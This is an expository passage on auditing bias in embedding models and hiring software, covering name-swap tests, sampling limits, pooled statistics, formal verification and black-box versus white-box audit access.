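Removing names altogether has the same limitation. Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend it for tasks where identity is irrelevant, and it worked very well on their 50 sets of paragraphs. A system that deletes names will pass every name-swap test, because the two CVs become identical. But Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, found that gender was still fairly easy to predict after names, pronouns and titles were removed from short biographies. They tested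 nine embedding models on synthetic CVs. A classifier identified gender correctly 97% to 99.5% of the time with the original biographies, and 74.5% to 80.2% of the time with the edited ones. The classifier also received details such as education and experience, so the biographies may not account for all of this accuracy. Still, a name-swap test would miss any bias that hiring software picked up from the information that remains.

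### From changed scores to changed ranks

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) uses a police search engine as its setting and reports ranks as well as scores. Dutta had a language model write 50 short incident reports and 20 queries, such as "Who broke into a house?". Four versions of each report described a person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and a fifth gave no race. Six embedding models, all from before 2025, scored the reports.

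On average, adding "White" made no significant difference to the score. The other three descriptors lowered it, and the drop was significant in every case except "Black" in reports that weren't about a crime. The effect sizes were tiny, all below 0.07.

Those effect sizes partly reflect how Dutta calculated them. In the published tests, Dutta pooled all six models, whose scores lie on different scales, so the spread used to calculate the effect size includes differences between models and between unrelated reports. For "Asian" in reports of violent crime, the effect size was 0.029, but the published test statistic (11.04, from 960 comparisons) implies that the average drop was about 0.36 of the standard deviation of the individual drops. The drop was small compared with the differences between reports, but much more consistent than 0.029 suggests. Neither number measures whether the drop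 would change a report's rank.

Dutta therefore also ranked the reports for each query and counted how many places separated each version from the one that mentions no race. The score gap in the table is the highest of the five versions' average scores minus the lowest.

| Model | Average score gap | Average rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
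| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

The OpenAI model text-embedding-ada-002 had the smallest score gap but the largest rank displacement. Its scores may be closer together, so that a small change moves a report past more of the others. For example, if ada-002's scores for neighbouring reports are about 0.0006 apart, a change of 0.0043 moves a report past seven others. If those of text-embedding-3-small are 0.0035 apart, a change of 0.0063 moves it past only one or two. Dutta doesn't publish the spacing, so this explanation is unconfirmed. The way the two measures are calculated could also explain the result, because a rise for one report cancels out a fall for another in the average scores, while rank displacement counts both moves.

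The raw score gap is a bad basis for choosing a model. Dutta advises police forces to replace all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with text-embedding-3-small, saying this reduces bias by 67%, a figure calculated from gaps of 0.0193 and 0.0063. The two models' scores don't share a scale, so the percentage has no clear meaning. The rank displacements are a better basis for the choice, and they also favor text-embedding-3-small.

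Even the ranks are easy to misread, because Dutta ranked all five versions of every report together. At best, two of the four versions with a race word are one place away from the version without, and the other two are two places away, for an average of 1.5. The 1.82 for text-embedding-3-small is close to that minimum, so the edits might hardly change the order in a real database, where each report appears once. A displacement of 7.44 corresponds to passing one or two different reports, not seven. The figures therefore don't fully support Dutta's concern that a displacement of more than five could hide some suspects from investigators. The displacement also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether reports about any one group moved down.

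Another problem is that the version without a race is one word shorter. In one of Dutta's examples, a report scored 0.589 with no race, 0.545 with "White" and 0.540 with "Black". About nine-tenths of the drop for "Black" came from mentioning a race at all. This example isn't typical. "White" made little difference on average, so the extra word alone can't explain why the other descriptors lowered the score. But the shorter version is the reference for every rank displacement and can also supply one of the two scores that define the score gap, so both measures may mix the effect of race with that of an added word. Comparing "White" directly with "Black" would avoid this, as would adding a neutral adjective such as "local" to the reference version. Grammar may also affect the results. Unless Dutta changed "A" to "An", the template "A {RACE} person" produced "A Asian person", an error that affects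 only one group.

Using CVs without names as a baseline causes a similar problem. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some chat models rated CVs lower when they included any name, and others rated them higher. If an auditor compared only CVs with Black names against nameless ones, a model that marked down every named CV would look racially biased.

Kong simulated rankings in which every candidate in a pool had the same name, then replaced that name with another in all the profiles at once. The top candidate changed in 17% of trials with 10 candidates and 45.5% with 50. If the new name changed every score by the same amount, the order would stay the same, so its effect must depend on the rest of the profile. This makes the ranking unstable but gives no group an advantage, because all the candidates share the new name.

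To measure an advantage, an auditor could change one candidate's name at a time and count how often that person enters or leaves the shortlist. Suppose 200 swaps from a White name to a Black name remove 14 people from the shortlist and add 6, while 200 swaps between two White names remove 9 and add 9. Both sets of swaps change the shortlist, but only the swaps from White to Black names produce a net loss (eight places).

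## What a limited number of tests can and cannot establish

If an auditor swaps the names on 200 CVs and finds that applicants with Black names lose a net eight places on a shortlist, that result directly describes only those 200 CVs. People who rely on the software also want to know about CVs that nobody tested, including their own. They may want support for an average-case claim or a worst-case claim. An average-case claim is about how often a model behaves in some way over a stated population of inputs, for instance that changing the name alters the outcome for fewer than 1 in 100 of the CVs a company receives. A worst-case claim is that changing the name never alters the outcome for any CV of a stated kind. Tests can provide good support for an average-case claim, but they can rarely establish a worst-case one.

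### Why passing every test isn't a guarantee

The usual argument is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different texts of 20 tokens, and a CV is far longer than that. Most of these texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10²⁰ texts would remain. A computer that embedded a million of them every second would need about three million years.

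A model could pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a text outside it. To rule this out, an auditor needs a further assumption, such as that small changes in wording cause only small changes in a score. That assumption is often reasonable, because training pushes models in this direction, but it isn't safe to take for granted. In the template tests by Seshadri and colleagues, replacing "is" with "was" raised one measure of gender bias from 22% to 67%.

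*Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) contains a machine-checked version of this argument for text encoders. The claim being tested might be that no coherent text has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to some target. Software can compute the similarity of any text, but someone has to judge whether the text is coherent. The claim is therefore certain only once someone has judged every text above 0.8 and found them all incoherent, since even one unjudged text could turn out to be coherent. The paper describes this result as "close to immediate once written down", but the proof treats the encoder as fully known, so seeing a model's weights would not by itself remove the difficulty.

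Tests are much better at refuting a claim that something never happens than at confirming it. If a vendor promises that names never affect its shortlists, a single CV that drops off the list after a name swap disproves the claim.

### Why the number of possible inputs matters less than it seems

Testing a limited number of randomly chosen inputs can support a claim about a model's average behavior, even when there are 10⁹⁴ possible inputs. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters has a margin of error of about three percentage points whether the country has 5 million voters or 500 million. The error depends on the sample size and how much the answers vary, and hardly at all on the population size.

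Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 queries at random from those that users send, and the system handles every one properly. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of it passing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, however many other queries users could have typed.

An upper limit of 1 failure in 1,000 queries is less reassuring when a system is heavily used. A system that answers a million queries a day could fail 1,000 times a day within that limit, though it might also never fail. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about 3 million tests without a failure. That much testing may be excessive for a film recommender, but wrongly rejecting 1,000 job applicants a day would be serious.

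The pollster's method also requires a random sample from the right population, which is often the hardest part. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define the gap between two groups as

μ(D, h) = E[h(X) | X in group 1] − E[h(X) | X in group 2]

where h is the model, D is the distribution of inputs, and E is the average over inputs X drawn from D. The gap depends on D as well as on the model, and Ajarra and Basu point out that inputs with negligible probability under D contribute almost nothing to it. The same embedding model can therefore have a small gap at one company and a large one at another.

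In an invented example, a search engine never fails on English queries but fails on 5% of Welsh ones, and 1% of its queries are in Welsh. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 3,000 queries contains about 30 in Welsh, and there is a 22% chance that none of the 3,000 fails. If none does, the auditor correctly reports that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but that limit applies only to the mix of queries sampled. If a customer in Wales installs the same software and half of its queries are in Welsh, the failure rate there will be 2.5%, 25 times the reported limit.

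An auditor who suspects a problem with Welsh can test 1,500 Welsh queries and 1,500 English ones, then weight the results by each language's share of real use. If no Welsh query fails, the failure rate for Welsh is below about 0.2%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses statistical methods for a related purpose, to bound the probability of rare unsafe behaviour in language models. Deliberate sampling is efficient when somebody has an idea of where the failures are, but it does little to find failures that nobody thought to look for.

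Ajarra and Basu let the auditing program choose each query based on earlier answers. Their limits on the number of queries depend on the complexity of the set of models that the audited one is assumed to belong to, not on the number of possible inputs. For a network with hundreds of millions of weights, that set is probably too complex for the limits to be of much practical use.

Inputs also change over time, and a provider may update or replace a model, or treat an auditor's queries differently from a customer's. Even without these problems, a sample can be effectively smaller than its case count. The calculations above assume independent cases, but Kong's 55,440 name swaps, for instance, shared just 60 first names.

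### How many cases a comparison needs

Bias audits compare groups, which takes more data than counting failures. Suppose about half of all applicants reach a shortlist, and an auditor wants to know the gap between two groups to within 0.02, or two percentage points. With n independent applicants in each group, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n)

Setting the margin equal to 0.02 gives n ≈ 4,800 per group. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. If only 5% of applicants reach the shortlist, about 900 per group would be enough, but a margin of two points is then coarse, because a group whose rate falls from 5% to 3% loses two-fifths of its places.

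The total grows quickly when the auditor wants an answer for each profession. With 28 professions, as in the Bias-in-Bios dataset, and ten groups, there are 280 combinations. At 4,800 cases per combination, the auditor needs about 1.3 million cases. Even with that many cases, if the auditor compares nine of the groups with the tenth in every profession, about 13 of the 252 resulting 95% confidence intervals will miss the true gap. To be 95% confident that all the intervals are right at once, the auditor would need roughly 17,300 cases per combination, or nearly 5 million in all.

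Swap tests need fewer cases because each CV serves as its own comparison. In the example of 200 swaps, 20 changed the shortlist, with 14 removing someone and 6 adding someone. If that pattern held generally, testing about 950 CVs would measure the net effect of a name to within 0.02. However, swapping names can't detect bias triggered by anything else in the CV.

A well-funded auditor could do all of this. Computing a million embeddings is cheap, but it is much harder to find thousands of realistic, independent CVs for each profession and to find out which groups the applicants belong to.

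### What pooled figures hide

An auditor with too few cases for each job can pool the jobs and report one overall figure, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The study used records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by the software company pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022.

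Applicants assessed with the pymetrics tool play online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then classifies each applicant as recommended or not recommended. Because the tool is not a text embedding model, the study provides no direct evidence about bias in embeddings, but the statistical problem is the same for any software that serves many employers.

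The team followed US guidelines on employment discrimination, under which a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. The table shows the results for all applications and for each position separately. The last column includes a correction for running many tests, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged positions.

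| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with enough data | Share with adverse impact | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, which agrees with the company's earlier analysis. Yet of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough data, and 82 of those (about one in ten) had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Slightly fewer applicants identified as Hispanic than as Black, so random variation alone should have produced at least a similar number of flags for Hispanic applicants, but it didn't.

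In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the team, Sarah Bana explains the masking with a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, which Bana says is roughly the pattern they found. With made-up numbers:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 35 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.70 |
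| Both together | 105 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.95 |

The warehouse figures do not help a rejected finance applicant. Narrower pooling can also hide differences. Across the management positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 9 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact before the correction and 5 did after it.

The affected positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants.) If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for Lichtenberg's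 *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026).

The researchers had no independent measure of who was suitable for a job. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions. That is plausible, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

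Analyzing each position separately also makes differences harder to detect, because the samples are smaller. If a position selects 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.70. With 100 people in each group, the difference is statistically significant. With 30 in each, it isn't, and the position passes. Pooling the positions gives a larger sample but can hide differences that cancel out. Reporting the separate figures with their confidence intervals at least shows readers which positions have inconclusive results.

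### Groups within groups

Broad groups can hide differences in the same way as broad categories of jobs. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of software that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the software accepts half of the applicants of each race and each gender. It passes separate audits by race and by gender, yet rejects every Black woman. This also happens in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common methods for making software fairer often satisfied the test for each broad group while leaving substantial gaps for combinations of groups.

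Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so nine attributes define 512 groups and 18 define 262,144. The amount of data needed grows far more slowly, because the chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows. An audit might estimate, for each group, the share of the whole population that belongs to the group and gets selected. With nine attributes, about 12,400 random cases are enough to estimate all 512 shares to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. With 18 attributes, about 20,200 cases are enough.

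This figure differs from the 1.3 million cases calculated earlier because Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 0.1% of applicants and its selection rate is 50 points too low, its score is 0.0005, far below the margin of 0.02. This kind of audit can find large harms to sizeable groups but could miss severe harm to a small one. Measuring the gap in every group to within two points still takes thousands of cases from each.

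Computation is the other obstacle. A computer can check 262,144 groups one by one, but 60 attributes would give about 10¹⁸, too many to check this way. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a badly treated group without checking them all is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance in data that may follow no rule exactly. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple kinds of rule. In practice, ordinary learning programs often solve it well enough, and the team used them to audit a real dataset with 18 protected attributes. An auditor can directly check any mistreated group that such a program finds, but one may still exist if the program finds none.

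An imperfect system also can't treat every conceivable group equally, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a group. So someone has to decide beforehand which attributes may define a group.

### Proof as an alternative to sampling

Researchers in formal verification try to prove worst-case claims mathematically. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property of the output. It searches for a proof that the property holds for every permitted input, or for a counterexample. The set of inputs can be infinite, such as all inputs in which each number lies within a given range.

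*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main technique, which is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. One of its examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the output is z = y₁ + y₂. Suppose we want to prove that z never exceeds 3.

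- Simple interval arithmetic puts both y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, so z lies between −4 and 4. This doesn't prove the property.
- In fact z = 2x₁, which never exceeds 2. The interval method misses this because it ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.
- The verifier can split the problem and treat positive and negative values of x₂ separately. In each half, the same arithmetic puts z between −3 and 3, which completes the proof.

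The ranges these methods compute can be too wide, as in the first attempt, and the answer is then "unknown". They are never too narrow, so a proof can be trusted unless the software has bugs or rounding errors. Splitting makes the ranges tighter but creates more cases to check.

The central difficulty is the number of cases. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two modes, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. For 300 units, 2ⁿ is about 10⁹⁰, so checking every combination is nearly as impractical as listing every 20-token text.

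Verification usually takes less work than the worst case, however. Katz and colleagues applied their verifier to 45 experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. Many of the ReLUs didn't need splitting, and the team proved several useful properties. For example, they proved that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, which no number of test flights could have established for every position and speed.

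### Certificates for fair vectors

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to an encoder similar to an embedding model. It turns a person's record into a vector for other software to use. In this method, a regulator writes a formula for which people count as similar. The encoder's provider takes one person's record and calculates the most that any number in the vector could change if that record were replaced with a similar one. The customer, who builds a classifier on the vectors, then proves that the classifier's decision stays the same throughout that range.

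For example, suppose Ana's vector is (0.4, 0.3) and the provider has proved that everyone similar to Ana has a vector whose numbers each differ from hers by at most 0.1. The customer's software accepts anyone for whom twice the first number minus the second is above zero. Ana scores 0.5. The lowest possible score in the range is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the software accepts everyone similar to Ana. The customer can establish this without knowing the regulator's formula or seeing Ana's original record.

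Ruoss and colleagues tested several formulas on standard datasets, and compared encoders trained for fairness with ordinary ones:

| Dataset | What may differ between similar people | Accuracy: ordinary, fair | People certified: ordinary, fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | Certain categories | 83.3%, 83.1% | 79.9%, 100% |
| German (credit records) | Certain categories, and numbers slightly | 76.0%, 70.0% | 68.0%, 95.5% |
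| Law School | Certain categories, and numbers slightly | 84.4%, 84.5% | 11.6%, 28.9% |

Each certificate covers one person, so a figure of 100% means the method certified everyone in the test data. Each new applicant needs a new certificate, which took about 0.3 seconds to produce for a census record. People without a certificate may also receive fair treatment, because the provider's range is wider than necessary. The method lowered accuracy by a negligible amount in some cases and by six points in another.

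This is a much stronger guarantee than a swap test can give, but the encoders were tiny. Most had a single hidden layer of 20 units, and their inputs were tables of facts about people, not text.

### How large a network researchers can verify

The yearly competition for verifiers gives a good idea of how far the field has come. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million weights as the largest network in the July 2026 event. That is about a fifth of the size of EmbeddingGemma 2, but it isn't a transformer. The competition's image-classifying transformers had between 68,000 and 76,000 weights, because their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. EmbeddingGemma 2 is roughly 10,000 times as large. Even for these small transformers, the property to be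 verified concerned only tiny changes to an image, at most 1/255 of the full range for each pixel.

Transformers are harder to verify partly because calculating how much attention each token gets involves multiplying computed values by one another. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain that existing methods approximate these products too loosely and often raise false alarms, and propose tighter bounds. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory for some wide networks by 34–39% by spreading the weights over two processors, which helps but is small compared with a factor of 10,000. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes work on small neighbourhoods of inputs for pretrained transformers such as BERT-tiny and GPT-2.

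Verifiers could improve quickly. Over two months, Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, did most of the work on the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. But faster tools would not make the problem less hard in the worst case, and nobody can yet run a general proof on an embedding model as large as the ones companies use.

One of the competition's tasks does involve text embeddings, but it covers less than that might suggest. Its designers took sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generated variants with the same meaning. An older embedding model, Sentence-BERT, turned the variants into vectors, which the designers reduced to 30 numbers each. They then drew the smallest box around each set of vectors. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the same answer everywhere within each box.

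The proof covers the classifier, not the embedding model. If a user words the question in a new way, its vector may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The box also includes points that no sentence produces, so the verifier may reject a classifier because of an input that could never occur. Testing is still needed to check how well the boxes represent real paraphrases, so the sampling problem remains.

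### Defining who counts as similar

A verifier can prove only properties that someone has written as a formula. Ruoss and colleagues give a readable formula for tabular data, in which two people are similar if their numerical attributes, such as income, differ by at most a set amount and all their categorical attributes except race are the same. They warn that even a careful regulator may build bias into such a rule without noticing. If income reflects past discrimination, for example, the formula counts the victims as different from everyone else, so the software can treat them differently and still be certified.

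For text, even a rough formula for similarity is hard to find. A woman and a man with the same ability may describe the same job in different words, and no simple rule for comparing the words in two CVs identifies such pairs. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for photographs by using a second model, which generates images, to define which pictures count as similar. This makes it possible to certify fairness for far more complex data, but the certificate is only as good as the second model's representation of what else changes in a picture when, say, a person's skin colour does.

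Other certificates apply directly to embeddings. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) derives a distance within which changes to an image can't alter which text a cosine search ranks first. The distance is larger when the top text scores well above the others. This suits images, whose pixels can change by small amounts, but not names, because there are no small steps between "Emily" and "Lakisha". *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers changes in meaning by assuming that cosine similarity to a concept's vector measures how strongly the concept is present. Association scores rest on a similar assumption. If it's wrong, the certificate doesn't establish robustness to changes in the concept, even if the mathematics is correct.

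For name swaps, a much simpler way to establish a worst-case claim is to list the permitted names and test them all. If the list has 10,000 names, a computer can score one CV against one vacancy under every name. If the CV stays on the shortlist each time, this proves that no listed name would have removed it. The method needs no verifier and works on a model of any size, even with black-box access. The result covers only that CV, vacancy, set of competing candidates and list of names, so the employer would have to repeat the check for other applicants. Combining each name with 10,000 possible surnames would raise the number of versions to 100 million.

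*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) develops this idea for embeddings. It uses one list of edits that shouldn't matter and adds a second list of edits that should. The certificate records the largest distance that any edit on the first list moves the vector and the smallest distance that any edit on the second list moves it. A model passes if the second distance is larger. Without the second list, a model that gave every text the same vector would get a perfect result, though it would be useless for search.

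For a recruiter, the first list might contain names and the second changes to a candidate's experience. Some current models could well fail such a test, since in Kong's study of an older model, swapping a name changed the score over seven times as much as changing a number did. Adding edits to either list can only make the test harder to pass, so an auditor who doubts a certificate can add more names and rerun the test.

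## What auditors can learn with and without access to the model's internals

An auditor can run a name test on a model without knowing how it works. Finding out why the name mattered, or which training examples caused the effect, takes more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place grey-box access, which reveals part of a model's internal workings, between black-box and white-box access. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For software that matches CVs to vacancies, the levels look roughly like this:

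| What the auditor can see | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Compare how often two groups get an invitation |
| Scores | Measure how far a name moves a CV towards the cut-off |
| Whole vectors | Calculate the closeness of any two texts; try to predict gender from a CV's vector |
| Weights and internal computations | Follow a name through the network; search for the wording that moves a score most |
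| Training data and records | Check whose past hiring outcomes supplied the training pairs |

Decisions, scores and vectors all count as black-box access, but they differ greatly in how much they reveal.

### What a whole vector adds

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 CVs and 1,000 vacancies. An embedding service returns a vector for each text, so after 2,000 requests the auditor can calculate all million similarities on an ordinary computer. On a recruitment site that answers only yes or no, the same comparisons would take a million applications, and a rejection wouldn't show how close the CV came to the cut-off. (Like Yadav's pairs of biographies, the million similarities aren't independent observations.)

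Vectors also allow a kind of test that normally requires access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. With black-box access, an auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who could see the internal computations could test whether a classifier can predict from them if a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both alike. A customer of an embedding service can run a similar test for gender, because search software that compares vectors has no other information about a CV. If the vectors contained no trace of gender, no ranking computed from them alone could depend on it. But an auditor can show only that certain classifiers failed to find a trace, and a better classifier might succeed.

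An auditor can't tell from a vector who else applied, where the employer set the cut-off, or what the other components of the system did. The auditor may also find that the name "Lakisha" lowers a score without learning which training pairs were responsible.

### How a model can pass an audit and then change

Yan and Zhang studied what an auditor can learn from yes-or-no answers alone in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022). To estimate the gap between two groups' acceptance rates to within ε, an auditor using ordinary random sampling needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², the same rule behind the sample sizes in the previous section. The estimate is accurate for the model that answered the queries, but the company could switch models after the audit. If the new model gives the same answers on every tested case, repeating the old queries won't reveal the switch.

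Their example has 2n people in one group, where n = 1/ε². Take ε = 0.1, so that n is 100 and the group consists of 200 women. To keep the arithmetic simple, the company rejects every man, so the gap is just the share of women it accepts. The auditor tests 100 of the women at random, and the model accepts 40 of them. Suppose the company's models are flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers for the 200 women. Then all of these are possible:

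| Model | Tested women accepted | Untested women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model during the audit | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Replacement with the smallest gap | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.20 |
| Replacement with the largest gap | 40 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.70 |

The auditor's estimate of 0.40 was exactly right at the time of the audit, but the tested answers are compatible with any gap from 0.20 to 0.70. A replacement model that gives the same tested answers can change the gap by as much as 0.50 if the first model treated all the untested women alike. For example, a model that rejects everyone has a gap of 0, while a replacement that accepts only the 100 untested women has a gap of 0.50.

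Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate would stay within ε of the truth for every model that agrees with the recorded answers. An auditor can achieve this when they know that the company uses a simple kind of rule. For example, a company might have 1,000 applicants with different amounts of experience and accept everyone above some cut-off. By testing the middle applicant and halving the range each time, the auditor can find the cut-off in about ten queries. The company then can't change its treatment of any of the 1,000 without contradicting an answer or abandoning that kind of rule.

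For rules that multiply each of d numbers by a weight and accept anyone whose total is above zero, the required number of queries grows like d × log(1/ε), given favourable assumptions about the inputs. For the 768 numbers of an EmbeddingGemma 2 vector and ε = 0.02, this is about 3,000 queries, against 2,500 for random sampling. Both figures leave out constant factors. The auditor needs no fewer queries at this precision but gains protection against a switch. At ε = 0.002, the number is about 4,800, against 250,000 for random sampling. The d × log(1/ε) estimate applies only if the embedding model stays fixed and the company can change nothing except the 768 weights of the final rule.

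Large networks offer no such protection. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can fit any data whatever, no way of choosing queries guards against a switch better than random sampling. The range of gaps compatible with the answers is

2 − (share of group 1 tested + share of group 2 tested)

where the maximum of 2 reflects that a gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. If the auditor tests 10% of each group, the range is still 1.8. The formula contains only the shares tested, so it makes no difference which people the auditor picks. The reason is that when every pattern of answers is possible, the answer for one CV says nothing about the answer for the next.

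No real model is quite that flexible, so Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can fit any answers on the tested cases and remain accurate elsewhere. They also trained four types of model, using 500 settings in total, on three tables of data about people, such as census records. With a tenth of each table tested, the more flexible types left a wider range of possible gaps. The range came close to its maximum on two of the tables, but the effect was weaker on the third, which concerned reoffending. Simple models left little room for manipulation on the two larger tables.

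These results concern yes-or-no classifiers, but an embedding service returns far more information with each answer. A replacement model would go unnoticed only if it reproduced thousands of decimals for every tested text. A provider could store the old vectors and return them whenever somebody sent a tested text again, but an ordinary update is very unlikely to match them by accident.

### Choosing queries to save effort

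Godinot and colleagues' theorem is about protection against a later switch. Choosing queries well can still save a lot of work when the aim is to measure the model as it is now. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) do this by training two small stand-in language models to reproduce the audited system's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. Their program then queries the audited system on the texts where the two models disagree most, and repeats. The final estimate is the midpoint of the two gaps.

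The gap is the difference in AUC between groups. A group's AUC is the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target.

| System audited | Target error | Chosen queries | Stratified random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
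| Hate speech filter | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The most striking saving, a factor of 41, came from a filter the team had deliberately made very biased by flipping labels in its training data. On the commercial model, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target and modest at the loose one. The method also needs a large pool of texts with known correct answers and known groups, which is often scarce. The interval between the two stand-ins isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap. It nearly always did for the filter, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is very different from the small models standing in for it.

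This kind of saving would matter to someone auditing a recruitment site that allows only a few hundred applications. It matters less for embedding services, where a million requests cost little.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because it makes rare failures hard to find. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each internal number would affect the output, and use this to guide a search for inputs that make the model fail. A black-box auditor has to search with much less guidance, or find an input that makes an open model fail and hope that it also works on the closed one. For a CV matcher, a guided search might find a harmless-looking phrase that sharply lowers an applicant's score. The search is harder with text than with images, but approximate methods exist.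 Once the auditor has found such a phrase, anybody with black-box access can confirm its effect.

They also point out that black-box tests can't separate a model from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test cases can fix those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. They suggest that companies worried about leaks let auditors run programs on company servers without copying the weights, or have auditors work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

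In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the random starting weights, so examining the data can't establish how the finished model behaves. Neither can examining the training procedure or the network's design. Only access to the trained model provides evidence about the system people encounter, and black-box access is the weakest form of such access. It exposes few trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on models of completely different design.

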